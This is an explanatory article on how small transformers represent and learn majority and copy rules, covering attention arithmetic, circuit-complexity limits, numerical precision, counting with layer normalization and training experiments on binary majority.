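# How Transformers Learn Majority and Copy Rules

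## The majority and copy tasks, and the transformer parts they test

A transformer is a neural network that takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or single symbols) and computes a prediction from them. Large language models are transformers with billions of trained parameters. Nobody can follow a computation that large by hand, so researchers also train very small transformers on rules that can be stated in one line. Majority and copy rules are two common choices. Under a majority rule, the answer depends on which symbol occurs most often, so 10110 gives "more 1s" and QRQ gives Q. Under a copy rule, the answer is a symbol from the input, so D should give D even if D was never in the training data.

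Both rules test attention, which a transformer uses to combine information from different positions by computing weighted averages. Finding the majority requires an average over the whole sequence, whereas copying requires passing on one symbol unchanged.

### Templates and wildcards

Much of the work on unseen symbols uses the template notation from *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?* (Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues, 2024). A template is a string in which some or all places hold wildcards, written as Greek letters. Substitution produces a concrete example by replacing every occurrence of a wildcard with the same token. Different wildcards must receive different tokens, and no wildcard may receive a token that the template already contains. For example, ααβST matches QQRST, but not QQQST, where α and β would both be Q, or QQSST, where β would be S, which the template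 already contains.

These conditions keep the labels consistent. Suppose the task is to tell whether two symbols are the same, with αα labelled +1 and αβ labelled -1. If α and β could both be replaced by Q, the string QQ would have both labels. A training set might contain AA, BB, AB and BA, and the test is whether the model then gives +1 to CC and -1 to CD.

The length-3 majority-token task, in which the model outputs the most frequent symbol itself, takes four templates:

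- ααα gives α
- ααβ gives α
- αβα gives α
- αββ gives β

In a string of three symbols, the first is α by definition, and each of the other two is either α or β. Boix-Adserà and colleagues write the template αββ, whose answer is β, as βαα with the answer α, which is the same rule with the letters exchanged. A string of length k needs 2^(k-1) templates, so length 5 needs 16. The length must be odd to prevent ties.

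The majority task can use more than two symbols. *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention* (2023) uses a version in which the input a, a, b, b, b, c, c gives the output b. Since b fills only three of the seven places, "majority" here means the most frequent symbol, even if it fills less than half the places.

### Four tasks that are easy to confuse

Binary majority is the simplest of these tasks. Zhu and Chiang (2026), in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, define it for strings of 0s and 1s of odd length n: the output is 1 if the string has at least (n+1)/2 ones, and 0 otherwise. Elimadi (2026) notes in *What Transformers Learn When They Solve MAJORITY* that an even-length string with equally many 0s and 1s has no majority, so an experimenter who leaves such strings in the data has to pick a label for them by convention.

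Template majority also has two possible answers, but its symbols can be anything. The label is +1 if the first symbol fills more than half of the remaining places, and -1 otherwise. Q is the majority token in QQR, but the label is -1 because Q fills only one of the two places after the first. QQRQ gets +1 because Q fills two of the last three.

The simplest copy task has the single template α with the answer α. A model might train on A, B and C, each with itself as the answer, and then be tested on D. Longer versions surround the symbol with other text, as in the template print("α"). The answer is still α, but the model has to pick it out first.

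| Task | Example | Answer | Must the model output an unseen symbol? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary majority | 10110 | more 1s | No. Both symbols occur in training |
| Template majority | QQRQ | +1 | No. New symbols occur only in the input |
| Majority-token | QRQ | Q | Yes, if Q is new |
| Copy | D | D | Yes, if D is new |

The last column marks a difference in difficulty. *When Symbol Names Should Not Matter* (Guan and Bradic, 2026) restricts its theory to tasks with a fixed set of labels because the model then needs only to make a decision that stays the same when the symbols are renamed. In the majority-token and copy tasks, the model must also give its highest score to a token that was never a correct answer in training. *To See the Unseen* (Lazić, Fowl and colleagues, 2026) also treats generating unseen tokens as considerably harder than calculating a numerical label.

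### One attention head, step by step

The basic unit of attention is the head. The model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token in its vocabulary. Training normally sets these numbers, and each token often has hundreds or thousands of them. This example needs only two per token, with Q embedded as (1, 0) and R as (0, 1). The input QRQ then becomes a table X with rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0).

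In the notation of Boix-Adserà and colleagues, a head computes

softmax(X W_K W_Qᵀ Xᵀ) X W_V W_Oᵀ

Each W is a matrix of numbers learned in training, and the superscript T means that its rows and columns are swapped. The four matrices affect the result only through two products. The query-key matrix, W_K W_Qᵀ, determines how strongly each position attends to the others. The value-output matrix, W_V W_Oᵀ, determines what an attended token contributes to the output.

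Suppose the query-key matrix has 2 in both diagonal entries and 0 elsewhere, and the value-output matrix is the identity, which leaves every vector unchanged. The answer comes from the last position, the second Q.

1. *Scores.* The head compares the last token with every token in the string, itself included. Q against Q gives 2 and Q against R gives 0, so the scores are 2, 0, 2.
2. *Softmax.* This function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Here e² is about 7.39 and e⁰ is 1, so the total is about 15.78 and the weights are roughly 0.47, 0.06 and 0.47. Softmax weights are always positive and always add up to 1.
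3. *Weighted average.* The head multiplies each token's vector by its weight and adds the results. That gives about (0.94, 0.06).
4. *Unembedding.* The model compares this vector with an output vector for every token in the vocabulary, multiplying entry by entry and summing. If the output vectors equal the embeddings, Q scores 0.94 and R scores 0.06. The answer is Q.

The answer is right partly because QRQ happens to end in its majority letter. On QQR the same head would read from the final R, attend mostly to that R, and give R as the answer, even though Q is the majority. Setting every entry of the query-key matrix to zero fixes this. All scores are then 0 and all three weights are one third (uniform attention), so for both QRQ and QQR the output is (2/3, 1/3), the shares of Q and R in the string.

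Trained models can learn much the same computation. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) translates trained transformers into short programs. For a model with one layer and one head trained on binary majority, it reports a program in which attention builds a histogram of the symbols, and the more common symbol then receives the higher output score. The program reproduced the model's answers with a match accuracy of 1.00. The model gives its answer at a separator token after the string, so the last symbol has no special influence on the result.

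The value-output matrix can change the answer even when the attention weights stay the same. If it swaps the two coordinates in the worked example, the output becomes (0.06, 0.94) and the answer changes to R, although the head still attends mostly to the Qs. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) makes this separation central to its account of attention, treating the choice of tokens to read from as independent of what the head reads from them and writes elsewhere. Majority and copy errors can therefore come from either the attention weights or the value-output matrix, and a head may produce the wrong symbol even when it attends to the right token.

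The original papers write the attention formula in slightly different ways. *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), which introduced the transformer, writes it as softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k)V, where Q, K and V are the inputs multiplied by the query, key and value matrices, and d_k is the dimension of the key vectors. Dividing by √d_k keeps the scores from growing with that dimension. Lazić and colleagues write W_Q W_Kᵀ where Boix-Adserà and colleagues write W_K W_Qᵀ, but this is only a difference in naming.

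A full transformer surrounds the head with other parts:

- The MLP (multilayer perceptron) is a small conventional network that processes the vector at each position separately, and it can turn a share such as 2/3 into a verdict such as +1.
- Positional encoding supplies information about where each token stands. A majority does not depend on it, and Zhu and Chiang leave it out of their main majority model, but "repeat the second symbol" is impossible without it.
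- Tied embeddings use one vector per token both as its embedding at the input and as its unembedding at the output. If the vectors of different tokens are nearly perpendicular and equally long, a head that passes a token's vector through unchanged has already copied the token.

Larger models run many heads side by side, add up their outputs and stack the layers. Most also rescale the vectors between steps, which is called layer normalization. Many small models in this field omit both layer normalization and the skip connections that add a layer's input to its output.

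### Represented, found, carried over

"Transformers can compute majority" can mean that some setting of the weights gives the right answers, that training produces such a setting, or that the trained model stays right on inputs unlike its training data, because they are longer or contain unseen symbols. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

To show that a transformer can represent a rule, it is enough to write down weights and prove that they work. The zero query-key matrix above is most of what such a proof needs for binary majority. *Provable Failure of Language Models in Learning Majority Boolean Logic via Gradient Descent* (2025) stresses that this kind of proof allows any choice of parameters. The proof therefore does not show which weights gradient descent will reach. Gradient descent is the standard training method, which changes the weights in small steps that reduce the error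 on the training examples.

A network can be able to represent a rule but never learn it through training. Boix-Adserà and colleagues show this for plain MLPs, which have no attention. A large enough MLP can approximate essentially any function, so some set of weights would label strings of unseen symbols correctly. But they prove that stochastic gradient descent, which trains on small random samples of the data, does not find those weights when the templates consist only of wildcards and have different labels, and more training does not help.

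A model can also represent a rule and learn it in training, then fail on inputs outside its training range. In Zhu and Chiang's INDEX task, the model must return the bit at a stated position in a string. A one-layer transformer can represent this rule, and their models learned it on strings of up to 51 bits. On strings ten times that length, mean accuracy was about 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

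The two tasks also test different kinds of generalization. Binary majority has no unseen symbols, so it can only test whether a model handles new lengths. The one-symbol copy task has a fixed length and tests whether the model can copy a symbol it didn't see in training.

*Inductive bias* often determines what a model does on new inputs. It is the preference, arising from the architecture and training procedure, for some solutions over others that also fit the training data. Suppose a model has learned to copy A, B and C. The rule "output whatever comes in" fits those examples perfectly, and so does a lookup table with three entries and an arbitrary answer for everything else. Both have zero training error, so distinguishing them requires a new input such as D.

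The bias can be strong and specific. Elimadi trained a tiny one-head transformer on odd-length binary majority from ten random starting points. In all ten runs, each token came to attend more to tokens of its own value instead of attending uniformly. Training also doesn't resemble a random draw from the possible weights. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) proves that a transformer with random weights almost surely fails to report the first symbol once strings are long enough, but in the paper's experiments, transformers reliably learned this task at moderate lengths.

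Researchers can also change the bias on purpose. Boix-Adserà and colleagues added two trainable numbers to each head. One scales an identity matrix added to the query-key matrix, and the other scales an identity matrix added to the value-output matrix. On several template tasks, this cut the training data needed by about a factor of ten.

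## How one attention head can compute a majority

The zero query-key matrix that returned the shares of Q and R also solves binary majority, and the same weights work at every length. Merrill, Sabharwal and Smith (2021), in *Saturated Transformers are Constant-Depth Threshold Circuits*, wrote the solution out for a transformer with one layer and one head:

1. Embed 0 as (1, 0) and 1 as (0, 1).
2. Set all query and key weights to zero, so that the head averages uniformly and returns the share of 0s and the share of 1s.
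3. Answer "more 1s" if the share of 1s is the larger one, which is the same as asking whether it exceeds one half.

For a string of 11 bits with six 1s, the head returns (5/11, 6/11), or about (0.455, 0.545), the fractions of 0s and 1s. Changing one of the 1s to a 0 swaps the two numbers and changes the majority from 1 to 0. The string's length affects the output only because the counts are divided by it, and softmax already does this division.

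At n = 1001, the closest cases are 501 ones and 500 ones. Their shares are about 0.5005 and 0.4995, a difference of about 0.001, compared with 0.09 at n = 11. In exact arithmetic, the threshold still separates them. But if the last step is a sigmoid, the usual function for turning a score into a probability, it turns a difference of 1/1001 between the shares into a probability of 0.50025, which favors the correct answer only very slightly.

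*Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (Chiang and Cholak, 2022) examines this problem, starting from a lemma that Michael Hahn proved in 2020. The lemma states that, under certain smoothness conditions, changing one input symbol changes a transformer's output by an amount that shrinks like 1/n, where n is the input length. For majority, this matters only when the numbers of ones and zeros are nearly equal. About 5 percent of random strings of length 1001 have 500 or 501 ones, and in a typical string of that length the two counts differ by 20 or 30.

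### Layer normalization as an amplifier

Layer normalization can enlarge the small difference. It subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation. Merrill and colleagues apply it to a vector whose first entry is the share of 1s minus the share of 0s and whose second entry is 0.

With six ones out of 11, the pair is (1/11, 0). The mean is 1/22 and both entries lie 1/22 away from it, so layer normalization gives (1, -1). With 501 ones out of 1001, the pair is (1/1001, 0), and the result is again (1, -1). Normalization removes the size of the difference and keeps its sign. Chiang and Cholak use the same effect to prove that if a transformer with layer normalization recognizes a language, adding one more layer can make its answers as confident as desired at every input length.

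The proof assumes exact normalization. Software adds a small constant ε to the variance to avoid dividing by zero, and this limits the gain. With ε = 10⁻⁵, a common setting, the first entry is 0.998 for the 11-bit string, 0.156 for the 1001-bit string and 0.016 for a string of 10,001 bits with one more 1 than 0s. Chiang and Cholak saw the same pattern in their constructions for other tasks. With ε above zero, normalization lowered the error measure, but the error still grew with length.

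### Why attending to one position is not enough

Much of the early theory of transformers replaced softmax with *hard attention*, which puts all the weight on the one position with the highest score, and on the leftmost such position if several tie. *Saturated attention* divides the weight equally among all positions that tie for the highest score. The difference shows on three positions, first with the scores from the earlier QRQ example and then with zero scores:

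| Scores | Hard | Saturated | Softmax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 0, 2 | 1, 0, 0 | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 0.47, 0.06, 0.47 |
| 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 |

When all attention scores are zero, a hard-attention head returns only the first symbol. On 01101 it returns 0, although most of the symbols are 1s. Adding heads and layers lets the model read more symbols, but any fixed number of them will be too few to read every symbol of a long enough string.

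The proof uses circuits. AC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve when the number of gate layers is the same for every input length and the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the length. The AND and OR gates may take any number of inputs. Hao, Angluin and Frank proved in 2022 that such circuits can simulate any hard-attention transformer.

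Majority lies outside AC⁰, the class of problems solvable by circuits with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with input length. Two layers can compute the majority of 11 positions, using one AND gate for every group of six positions and an OR gate that fires if any AND gate does. This design takes 462 AND gates for 11 positions and about 2 × 10²⁹ for 101. Results from the early 1980s show that no design can stay within both limits, so no hard-attention transformer computes majority for every input length.

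TC⁰ extends AC⁰ with threshold gates, which output 1 if at least k of their inputs are 1. A single threshold gate with k = 6 computes majority on 11 bits. Averaging the bits uniformly and checking whether the result exceeds one half computes the same function, so one averaging head avoids a limit that applies to any fixed number of hard-attention heads. Ordinary softmax attention can do this averaging because its weights are exactly uniform when all scores are zero.

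Merrill and colleagues also prove that saturated transformers whose numbers are floats (fractions with a power of two as denominator) can compute only functions in TC⁰. The restriction to floats is essential because, with arbitrary fractions, a single sum could encode the entire string, and the next function could then do all the computation. For example, a 1 in position i could contribute 1 divided by the i-th prime. The string 101 would then give 1/2 + 1/5 = 7/10, and the denominator 10 = 2 × 5 shows that the 1s are in positions one and three.

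The hard-attention theories also fail as predictions. They class majority as hard, but *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026), which compared seven theories with experiments, found that small transformers learn it.

### The same construction as a program

C-RASP is a small programming language that Yang and Chiang (2024), in *Counting Like Transformers*, designed so that every program in it translates into a standard softmax transformer. Only one operation moves information between positions:

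C(i) := #[j ≤ i] P(j)

It counts the positions up to and including i at which the statement P is true. Let Q₁(j) mean "the symbol at position j is 1", and Q₀(j) the same for 0. Majority then takes three lines:

- C₁(i) := #[j ≤ i] Q₁(j)
- C₀(i) := #[j ≤ i] Q₀(j)
- M(i) := C₀(i) < C₁(i)

The value of M at the last position is the answer.

To translate a count, Yang and Chiang set the query and key matrices to zero. Their transformers are causal, so each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, and a start symbol precedes the string. The head at position i therefore averages over i + 1 tokens and produces C(i)/(i + 1), where C(i) is the count up to that position. At the end of 10110, the counts of 1s and 0s, 3 and 2, appear as 3/6 and 2/6. Because the denominators are the same, the transformer can compare the counts without undoing the division.

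The feed-forward layer (the MLP) compares the counts. Counts are whole numbers, so if the 1s lead, they lead by at least one. The layer can therefore clip the difference to +0.5/(i + 1) if the 1s lead and to -0.5/(i + 1) otherwise. For 10110, the value is +1/12. The layer also clips the remaining entries of the vector to one of these two values, and layer normalization then scales every entry to +1 or -1. The next layer receives a "true" or "false" whose size doesn't depend on the string's length. This step discards the counts, which the program no longer needs.

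C-RASP relies on uniform averaging, so it suits majority much better than copying. Altabaa and colleagues point out that it can't retrieve a token by its content, and they prove that some lookup tasks that one softmax head solves efficiently need exponentially large C-RASP programs.

### How many bits a majority needs

The constructions so far assume exact numbers, but computers round. Bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training large models, keeps eight significant binary digits. Its values are about 0.002 apart just below 0.5 and about 0.004 apart just above it. As a result, 500/1001 and 501/1001 both round to 0.5, and no later layer can distinguish them.

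The share 502/1001 also rounds to 0.5. A rule that answers "more 1s" only above 0.5 is therefore wrong for every string with 501 or 502 ones, which is about 5 percent of random strings of this length. For odd n, the two shares closest to one half first round to the same value at n = 513. With the 24 significant bits of the standard 32-bit format, they stay distinct up to about n = 33 million.

If the value-output matrix maps each 1 to +1 and each 0 to -1, the head returns +1/1001 or -1/1001. Bfloat16 can distinguish these two values because its steps are much finer near zero. But the running sum inside the head still needs more precision than bfloat16 provides, because 0.5 plus 1/1001 rounds back to 0.5.

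If a transformer rounds every operation to a fixed number of bits, however many, its attention weights become zero beyond some input length, and the head can no longer attend to anything. Yang, Cadilhac and Chiang (2025), in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, avoid this by leaving the sums inside attention unrounded and rounding only the final quotient. They prove that, with this rounding, transformers with k layers recognize exactly the same languages as C-RASP programs in which counts are nested k deep. The majority program has no count inside another count, so one layer is enough.

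London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, study transformers without this exemption. Their transformers receive extra filler symbols, called pause tokens, which give the model more positions to compute in. If the number of bits per value stays constant as the input grows, these transformers compute exactly AC⁰, even with many pause tokens. They therefore cannot compute majority for every input length, whether they use softmax or hard attention. If the number of bits grows with the logarithm of the input length, the class becomes TC⁰, which includes majority. This growth is slow, since telling apart fractions that differ by 1/n takes roughly log₂ n bits, which is about ten for n = 1001 and one more each time the length doubles.

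Their result also applies to quantization, the practice of storing a model's numbers in fewer bits to save memory. Rounding both the weights and the intermediate values to a constant number of bits restricts the model to AC⁰, but rounding only the weights does not, as long as the feed-forward layers can still apply exact thresholds. The majority head shows why, since its weights are simple numbers such as 0 and 1 and only the average needs many digits.

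These statements apply to inputs of unlimited length, and they depend on the details of the arithmetic. London and Kanade assume that values too large for the number format stay at its maximum. If the values wrapped around instead, the class would change. They left the constant-precision case out of their experiments because testing it would have required either unrealistically long inputs or heavily quantized models, which trained badly. For a real model, the practical question is whether the format has enough digits for the length of its inputs.

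### A fraction is not a count

A uniform head returns 3/5 for both 10110 and 1011010110, although the second string has twice as many 1s. This doesn't matter for majority, which depends only on whether the fraction of 1s is above one half. Reporting the number of 1s is harder, because the answer changes with every additional 1.

In *Counting with Attention and LayerNorm*, Shaffy, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) measure how much harder counting is. Their model is a single attention head without a feed-forward layer or positional encoding. The input is a string of at most L spaces and letters, followed by a boundary symbol. The model must output a single number that, rounded to the nearest integer, equals the number of spaces.

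Softmax attention provably cannot give the exact count with finite weights. In the basic construction, an input with n spaces and no letters produces the output γn/(n + γ), where γ is the attention weight of the boundary symbol relative to that of one space. Each further space adds a little less than the one before. With γ = 1,000, an input of 100 spaces gives 90.9. With γ = 20,000, it gives 99.502, which rounds correctly to 100.

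In general, γ must grow like L². The useful signal then shrinks by the same factor, and the output weights have to magnify it again. Shaffy and colleagues express the cost as the smallest limit on the length (norm) of every trained vector that still allows correct counting up to L. For a fixed number of dimensions d, the cost depends on where normalization sits and on whether it includes a trainable scale:

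| Attention | Normalization | Norm needed to count to L |
|---|---|---|
| Linear (no softmax) | None | Constant |
| Softmax | After attention, trainable scale | Grows like L^(3/4) |
| Softmax | None | Grows like L |
| Softmax | Before attention, trainable scale | Grows like L |
| Softmax | After attention, no trainable scale | Grows like L^(3/2) |
| Softmax | Before attention, no trainable scale | No norm is enough beyond a length of order e^√d |

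Linear attention adds up tokens without dividing by the total weight, so every space contributes the same amount and the count is exact. This confirms that the division in softmax makes counting difficult.

The figure in the second row is surprisingly low, given that normalization discards the size of the vector. The count survives because the vector's direction also carries it. As the number of spaces grows, the normalized vector moves along a circular arc, which is nearly straight at its start. Suppose the spaces contribute a tenth as much as the boundary symbol. The softmax division then distorts the output by 10 percent, while normalization distorts it by only 0.5 percent. With less distortion, the counts can spread out further, so the output needs less magnification. A trainable scale lowers the figure again because it shares the magnification with the output vector.

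Shaffy and colleagues also consider a model that has a separate output vector for every possible count and picks the one with the highest score. Its norms can stay bounded at every length because the counts only need to be in the right order and can be unevenly spaced. However, the model must store L + 1 output vectors, and its winning margins shrink as L grows. Binary majority is close to this case but has only two answers to store. Fixed weights work at every length, and the margin near a tie shrinks as L grows.

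Trained models showed the same division. With normalization after attention and L = 1,000, the model with a single output placed all 1,001 counts within an arc of 0.0002 radians and needed output weights that grew with L. The model with one vector per count spread the counts over 1.7 radians and kept every vector's norm below 7, but its smallest winning margin fell from about 10⁻³ at L = 100 to 10⁻⁶ at L = 1,000. Only one of its three training runs at L = 1,000 classified every input correctly.

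An earlier paper, *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (Yehudai et al., 2024), instead related the limit on counting to vocabulary size. According to Shaffy and colleagues' summary, one of its constructions needs enough embedding dimensions to represent every symbol, and another needs a feed-forward network that becomes steeper as the counts get larger. Neither requirement is an obstacle for binary majority, because it has only two symbols and a single threshold.

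### From a construction to a trained model

The hand-built head shows that one layer and one head are enough for binary majority, given enough digits, but not that training will find such weights. The standard example of this gap is parity, the task of saying whether the number of 1s is odd. Chiang and Cholak built a two-layer transformer that made no parity errors on strings of up to 1,000 bits, but the transformers they trained on the task failed to learn it. London and Kanade also trained a two-layer model on parity. It never did better than chance at any length when they trained it on the final answer alone, and it succeeded only when they added labels for intermediate steps.

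The comparison by Altabaa and colleagues suggests that this weakness is general. In their tests, predictions that a task is hard for transformers were much more reliable than predictions that it is easy, which tend to rest on hand-built solutions. Predictions based on TC⁰ said transformers could solve 17 of the 19 tasks, but they matched what small transformers learned on only 10. Predictions based on C-RASP, which has a narrower set of operations, matched on 16.

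Training does solve majority, though not necessarily with zero query and key weights. Exact solutions become rarer as strings get longer because, as Zhu and Chiang note, the decision boundary has to fit into a shrinking gap between the two central counts.

Training can produce much worse weights than those proven to exist. Shaffy and colleagues capped the norm of every vector at 3,000 in the model with a trainable scale after attention. Under this cap, their construction is guaranteed to count correctly up to 86,535, but the best trained model reached 10,000.

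## What gradient descent learns when trained on majority

A transformer can solve binary majority with its query and key weights set to zero, but many other settings also work, and training may reach any of them. *What Transformers Learn When They Solve MAJORITY* examined which one training reaches, using a model small enough that two numbers fully describe its attention.

The model has one layer and one head, and each token's embedding is a single number. The model averages the head's outputs across all positions (mean pooling), and a linear classifier turns the average into an answer. It has no positional encoding, feed-forward layer, layer normalization or skip connection. Elimadi trained the model on 1,000 random 11-bit strings for 20 passes, and repeated this from ten random starting points. Each test used 200 new strings. With the Adam optimizer, all ten runs scored 100 percent on strings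 of length 301, about 27 times the training length.

### Clustering instead of uniform attention

With one-number embeddings, the query-key matrix is also a single number, and the attention score between two tokens is that number times the product of their embeddings. In the trained models, 0 and 1 had embeddings of opposite sign, so two equal tokens had a score of about +0.55 and two different tokens had a score of about -0.55. Uniform attention requires these scores to be equal, but in all ten runs they differed by about 1.10. Elimadi calls this solution clustering, because tokens attend mostly to others of the same value.

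Softmax turns a gap of 1.10 into a weight ratio of e^1.10, or about 3. For a string with six 1s and five 0s, the calculation is:

1. Each 1 gives three times as much weight to a 1 as to a 0, so the 1s get 18/(18 + 5), or 0.783, of its attention.
2. Each 0 does the reverse, so the 1s get 6/(6 + 15), or 0.286, of its attention.
3. Mean pooling averages over six 1s and five 0s, which gives 0.557.

Uniform attention would give 6/11, or 0.545. Clustering moves the result slightly further from one half, which makes this close case a little easier to classify. The pooled fraction depends only on the share of 1s and exceeds one half exactly when 1s are the majority, so clustering works at every length, like uniform attention.

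Elimadi leaves open why the gap settles at 1.10, but a short calculation suggests a reason. Suppose a token gives r times as much weight to equal tokens as to different ones. Near a tie, a small change in the share of 1s then changes the pooled fraction by

(r² + 4r - 1)/(r + 1)²

times as much. This factor is 1 under uniform attention (r = 1), peaks at 1.25 when r = 3, and falls back towards 1 as r grows, because tokens that attend only to their own kind just report their own value. The gap that gives r = 3 is ln 3, or 1.099. Training seems to have found the gap that separates near-ties best.

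Elimadi also trained the model with saturated attention. On 11-bit strings, only five of the ten runs found a correct solution, and their gaps ranged from 0.09 to about 12. With 10,000 to 30,000 training strings, the runs succeeded reliably. The gaps can vary this widely because saturated attention depends only on which score is highest, so any positive gap makes each token attend only to its own kind. The run with a gap of 0.09 therefore behaves like the most extreme clustering, even though its weights are close to the uniform construction.

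### Mean pooling already averages

Mean pooling limits what we can learn about attention from this experiment. If every token attended only to itself, the pooled output would still be the share of 1s, so the model doesn't need attention to count them.

Clustering depends on the pooling. If the model in the example above took its answer from a single position, the output would be 0.783 at any 1 and 0.286 at any 0, so the model would repeat the symbol at that position and be wrong at every 0. The majority model in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* does take its answer from one position, so its attention has to do the counting. Clustering may therefore be specific to models that average a second time after the head.

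### Optimizers and model size

The choice of optimizer made a large difference. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) multiplies every parameter's gradient by the same learning rate, while Adam adjusts the step for each parameter to the size of its recent gradients. AdamW is a version of Adam that also shrinks the weights a little at each step, and Elimadi uses the two names interchangeably. At length 301, the results were:

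| Embedding dimension | AdamW, mean accuracy | SGD |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | Chance |
| 52 | 100% | Below 96% |
| 112 | about 97.6% | Below 96% |
| 512 | about 88.3% (three of ten runs near chance) | Below 96% |
| 1,024 | about 73.5% (six of ten runs failed) | About 95% |

SGD began to learn only once the dimension reached about 15. Elimadi suggests that Adam does better because training has to raise one score and lower the other, and that too much capacity makes Adam unstable.

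The first explanation is doubtful because the pooled model can solve majority with both scores at zero. SGD only had to give 0 and 1 different embeddings and put the classifier's threshold in the right place. The learning rate could explain both results. Elimadi lists a single rate, 0.01, and reports no search over others. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, however small the gradient is. The same rate therefore changes the output of a wide model much more than that of a narrow one. For SGD, a rate of 0.01 may be too slow for 20 passes through the data. Separating these effects would require tuning the rate for each optimizer and dimension.

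### Ties in the training data

Models trained on even-length strings generalized much worse, and Elimadi traced this to ties. Of the 4,096 strings of length 12, 924 have six 1s and six 0s, so a random string has a 22.6 percent chance of being a tie. Elimadi labelled ties 0 and compared five kinds of training data, testing each at length 100:

| Training strings | Ties | Labels 0/1 | Mean accuracy | Worst run |
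|---|---|---|---|---|
| Odd length, random | 0% | 50/50 | 95.5% | 88.0% |
| Even length, random | about 22% | about 61/39 | 70.9% | 65.0% |
| Even length, ties removed | 0% | 50/50 | 95.8% | 88.0% |
| Even length, extra ties | 30% | 50/50 | 54.5% | 48.5% |
| Even length, ties removed, unbalanced labels | 0% | 35/65 | 95.8% | 87.5% |

Removing the ties restored accuracy, even with unbalanced labels. The ties therefore caused the drop in accuracy, rather than even length or label balance.

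The first row seems to conflict with the 100 percent reported earlier for models trained on odd lengths. The likely reason is the test length. Strings of length 301 cannot tie, but about 8 percent of random strings of length 100 do, and the correct answer for those is 0 by convention. Training on odd lengths includes no ties, so a model gets every tie right if its threshold happens to lie slightly above one half and every tie wrong if it lies slightly below. If half the runs fell on each side, mean accuracy would be about 96 percent, close to the 95.5 percent in the table. Elimadi doesn't mention removing ties from the test strings.

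A similar argument about the threshold may explain the second row. Elimadi instead argues that ties stop clustering from forming, because a balanced string contains as much evidence for clustering as against it, and the label 0 conflicts with any clustering solution. But Elimadi also describes the softmax runs as tightly clustered around a gap of 1.10, without making an exception for even-length training.

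A shifted threshold fits the results better. At length 12, the model must answer 0 for six 1s and 1 for seven. A classifier with its threshold midway between these cases switches its answer when the share of 1s reaches about 0.54. This causes no errors at length 12, but at length 100 it misclassifies every string with 51 to 54 ones. About 28 percent of random strings fall in that range, so accuracy would be about 72 percent, close to the observed 70.9 percent. Accuracy would keep falling with length, because the share of 1s in longer random strings tends to be closer to one half, and Elimadi found a steady decline. The 54.5 percent in the fourth row is about what a model would score at length 100 by always answering 0.

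If this explanation is right, the models learned a majority rule with a slightly wrong cutoff, and almost all their errors should be on strings with a narrow majority of 1s. Elimadi doesn't report which strings the models got wrong.

### Average sensitivity

Small transformers learn majority but have great trouble with parity, although both answers depend on every bit. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, explain the difference with average sensitivity, which is the number of bits in a string that would each change the answer if flipped, averaged over all strings of that length.

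For parity, every flip changes the answer, so the average sensitivity at length 11 is 11. For majority, a single flip matters only if the string has five or six 1s:

- 462 strings have six 1s, and flipping any of the six 1s changes the answer.
- 462 strings have five 1s, and flipping any of the six 0s changes the answer.

That makes 5,544 flips over 2,048 strings, an average of about 2.7 per string. Majority's average sensitivity grows only as the square root of the length, so at length 301 it is about 14, compared with 301 for parity.

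Sensitivity affects training because one flipped bit barely changes an average over a long string. A model whose output must change with every flip has to magnify these small changes, either with large weights or through layer normalization. A tiny change in the weights can then change the magnification, and therefore many of the model's answers.

Hahn and Rofin measure this fragility as *sharpness*, the average squared change in the output after a small random shift to all the parameters. For a wide transformer that answers +1 or -1, they prove that the sharpness on very long inputs is at least about the average sensitivity divided by the length. This ratio is always 1 for parity, so a solution works only in a tiny region of parameter space, which gradient descent can easily miss. For majority, the ratio is 0.25 at length 11 and 0.05 at length 301, and it keeps shrinking. The theorem therefore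 implies no such restriction for majority, which should be easier to learn.

Their experiments agree with this. They trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits, with ten random starts for each task and length. Sharpness rose steadily with length for parity, but for majority it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. In another test, they trained transformers on part of the 1,024 strings of length 10, labeled by a random rule. On the remaining strings, the models followed a less sensitive rule than the true one, and the effect was stronger with fewer training strings.

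*Trapped by simplicity* (2026) argues that this preference also makes transformers worse at learning Boolean functions when the input bits are noisy.

Low sensitivity doesn't guarantee that training will succeed. The theorem describes the region around a solution in the limit of long inputs, and Hahn and Rofin note that it doesn't cover the path training takes. In the comparison by Altabaa and colleagues, sensitivity correctly predicted whether small transformers would learn a task for six of the nine tasks it applied to. The other three had low enough sensitivity to count as easy, but the transformers failed to learn them.

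### When only some of the bits vote

In a harder version of majority, only k of the d bits vote, and the model has to learn which ones from examples. With k = 11 and d = 22, there are 705,432 possible sets of voting bits.

Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Provable Failure of Language Models in Learning Majority Boolean Logic*, claim that gradient descent cannot solve this problem. Their theorem makes four assumptions:

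- The bits are random, and the voters are a fixed proportion of them.
- The learner sees only the final label, +1 or -1, for each string.
- The number of gradient steps grows no faster than a fixed power of d.
- The gradients come from an *oracle*, a procedure that can replace the true gradient with its average over all possible groups of voters.

They claim that under these assumptions, the mean squared error stays close to 1 even with exponentially many examples. A model that always outputs 0 has an error of exactly 1, so if they are right, training achieves almost nothing. The claim covers every differentiable model, not only transformers.

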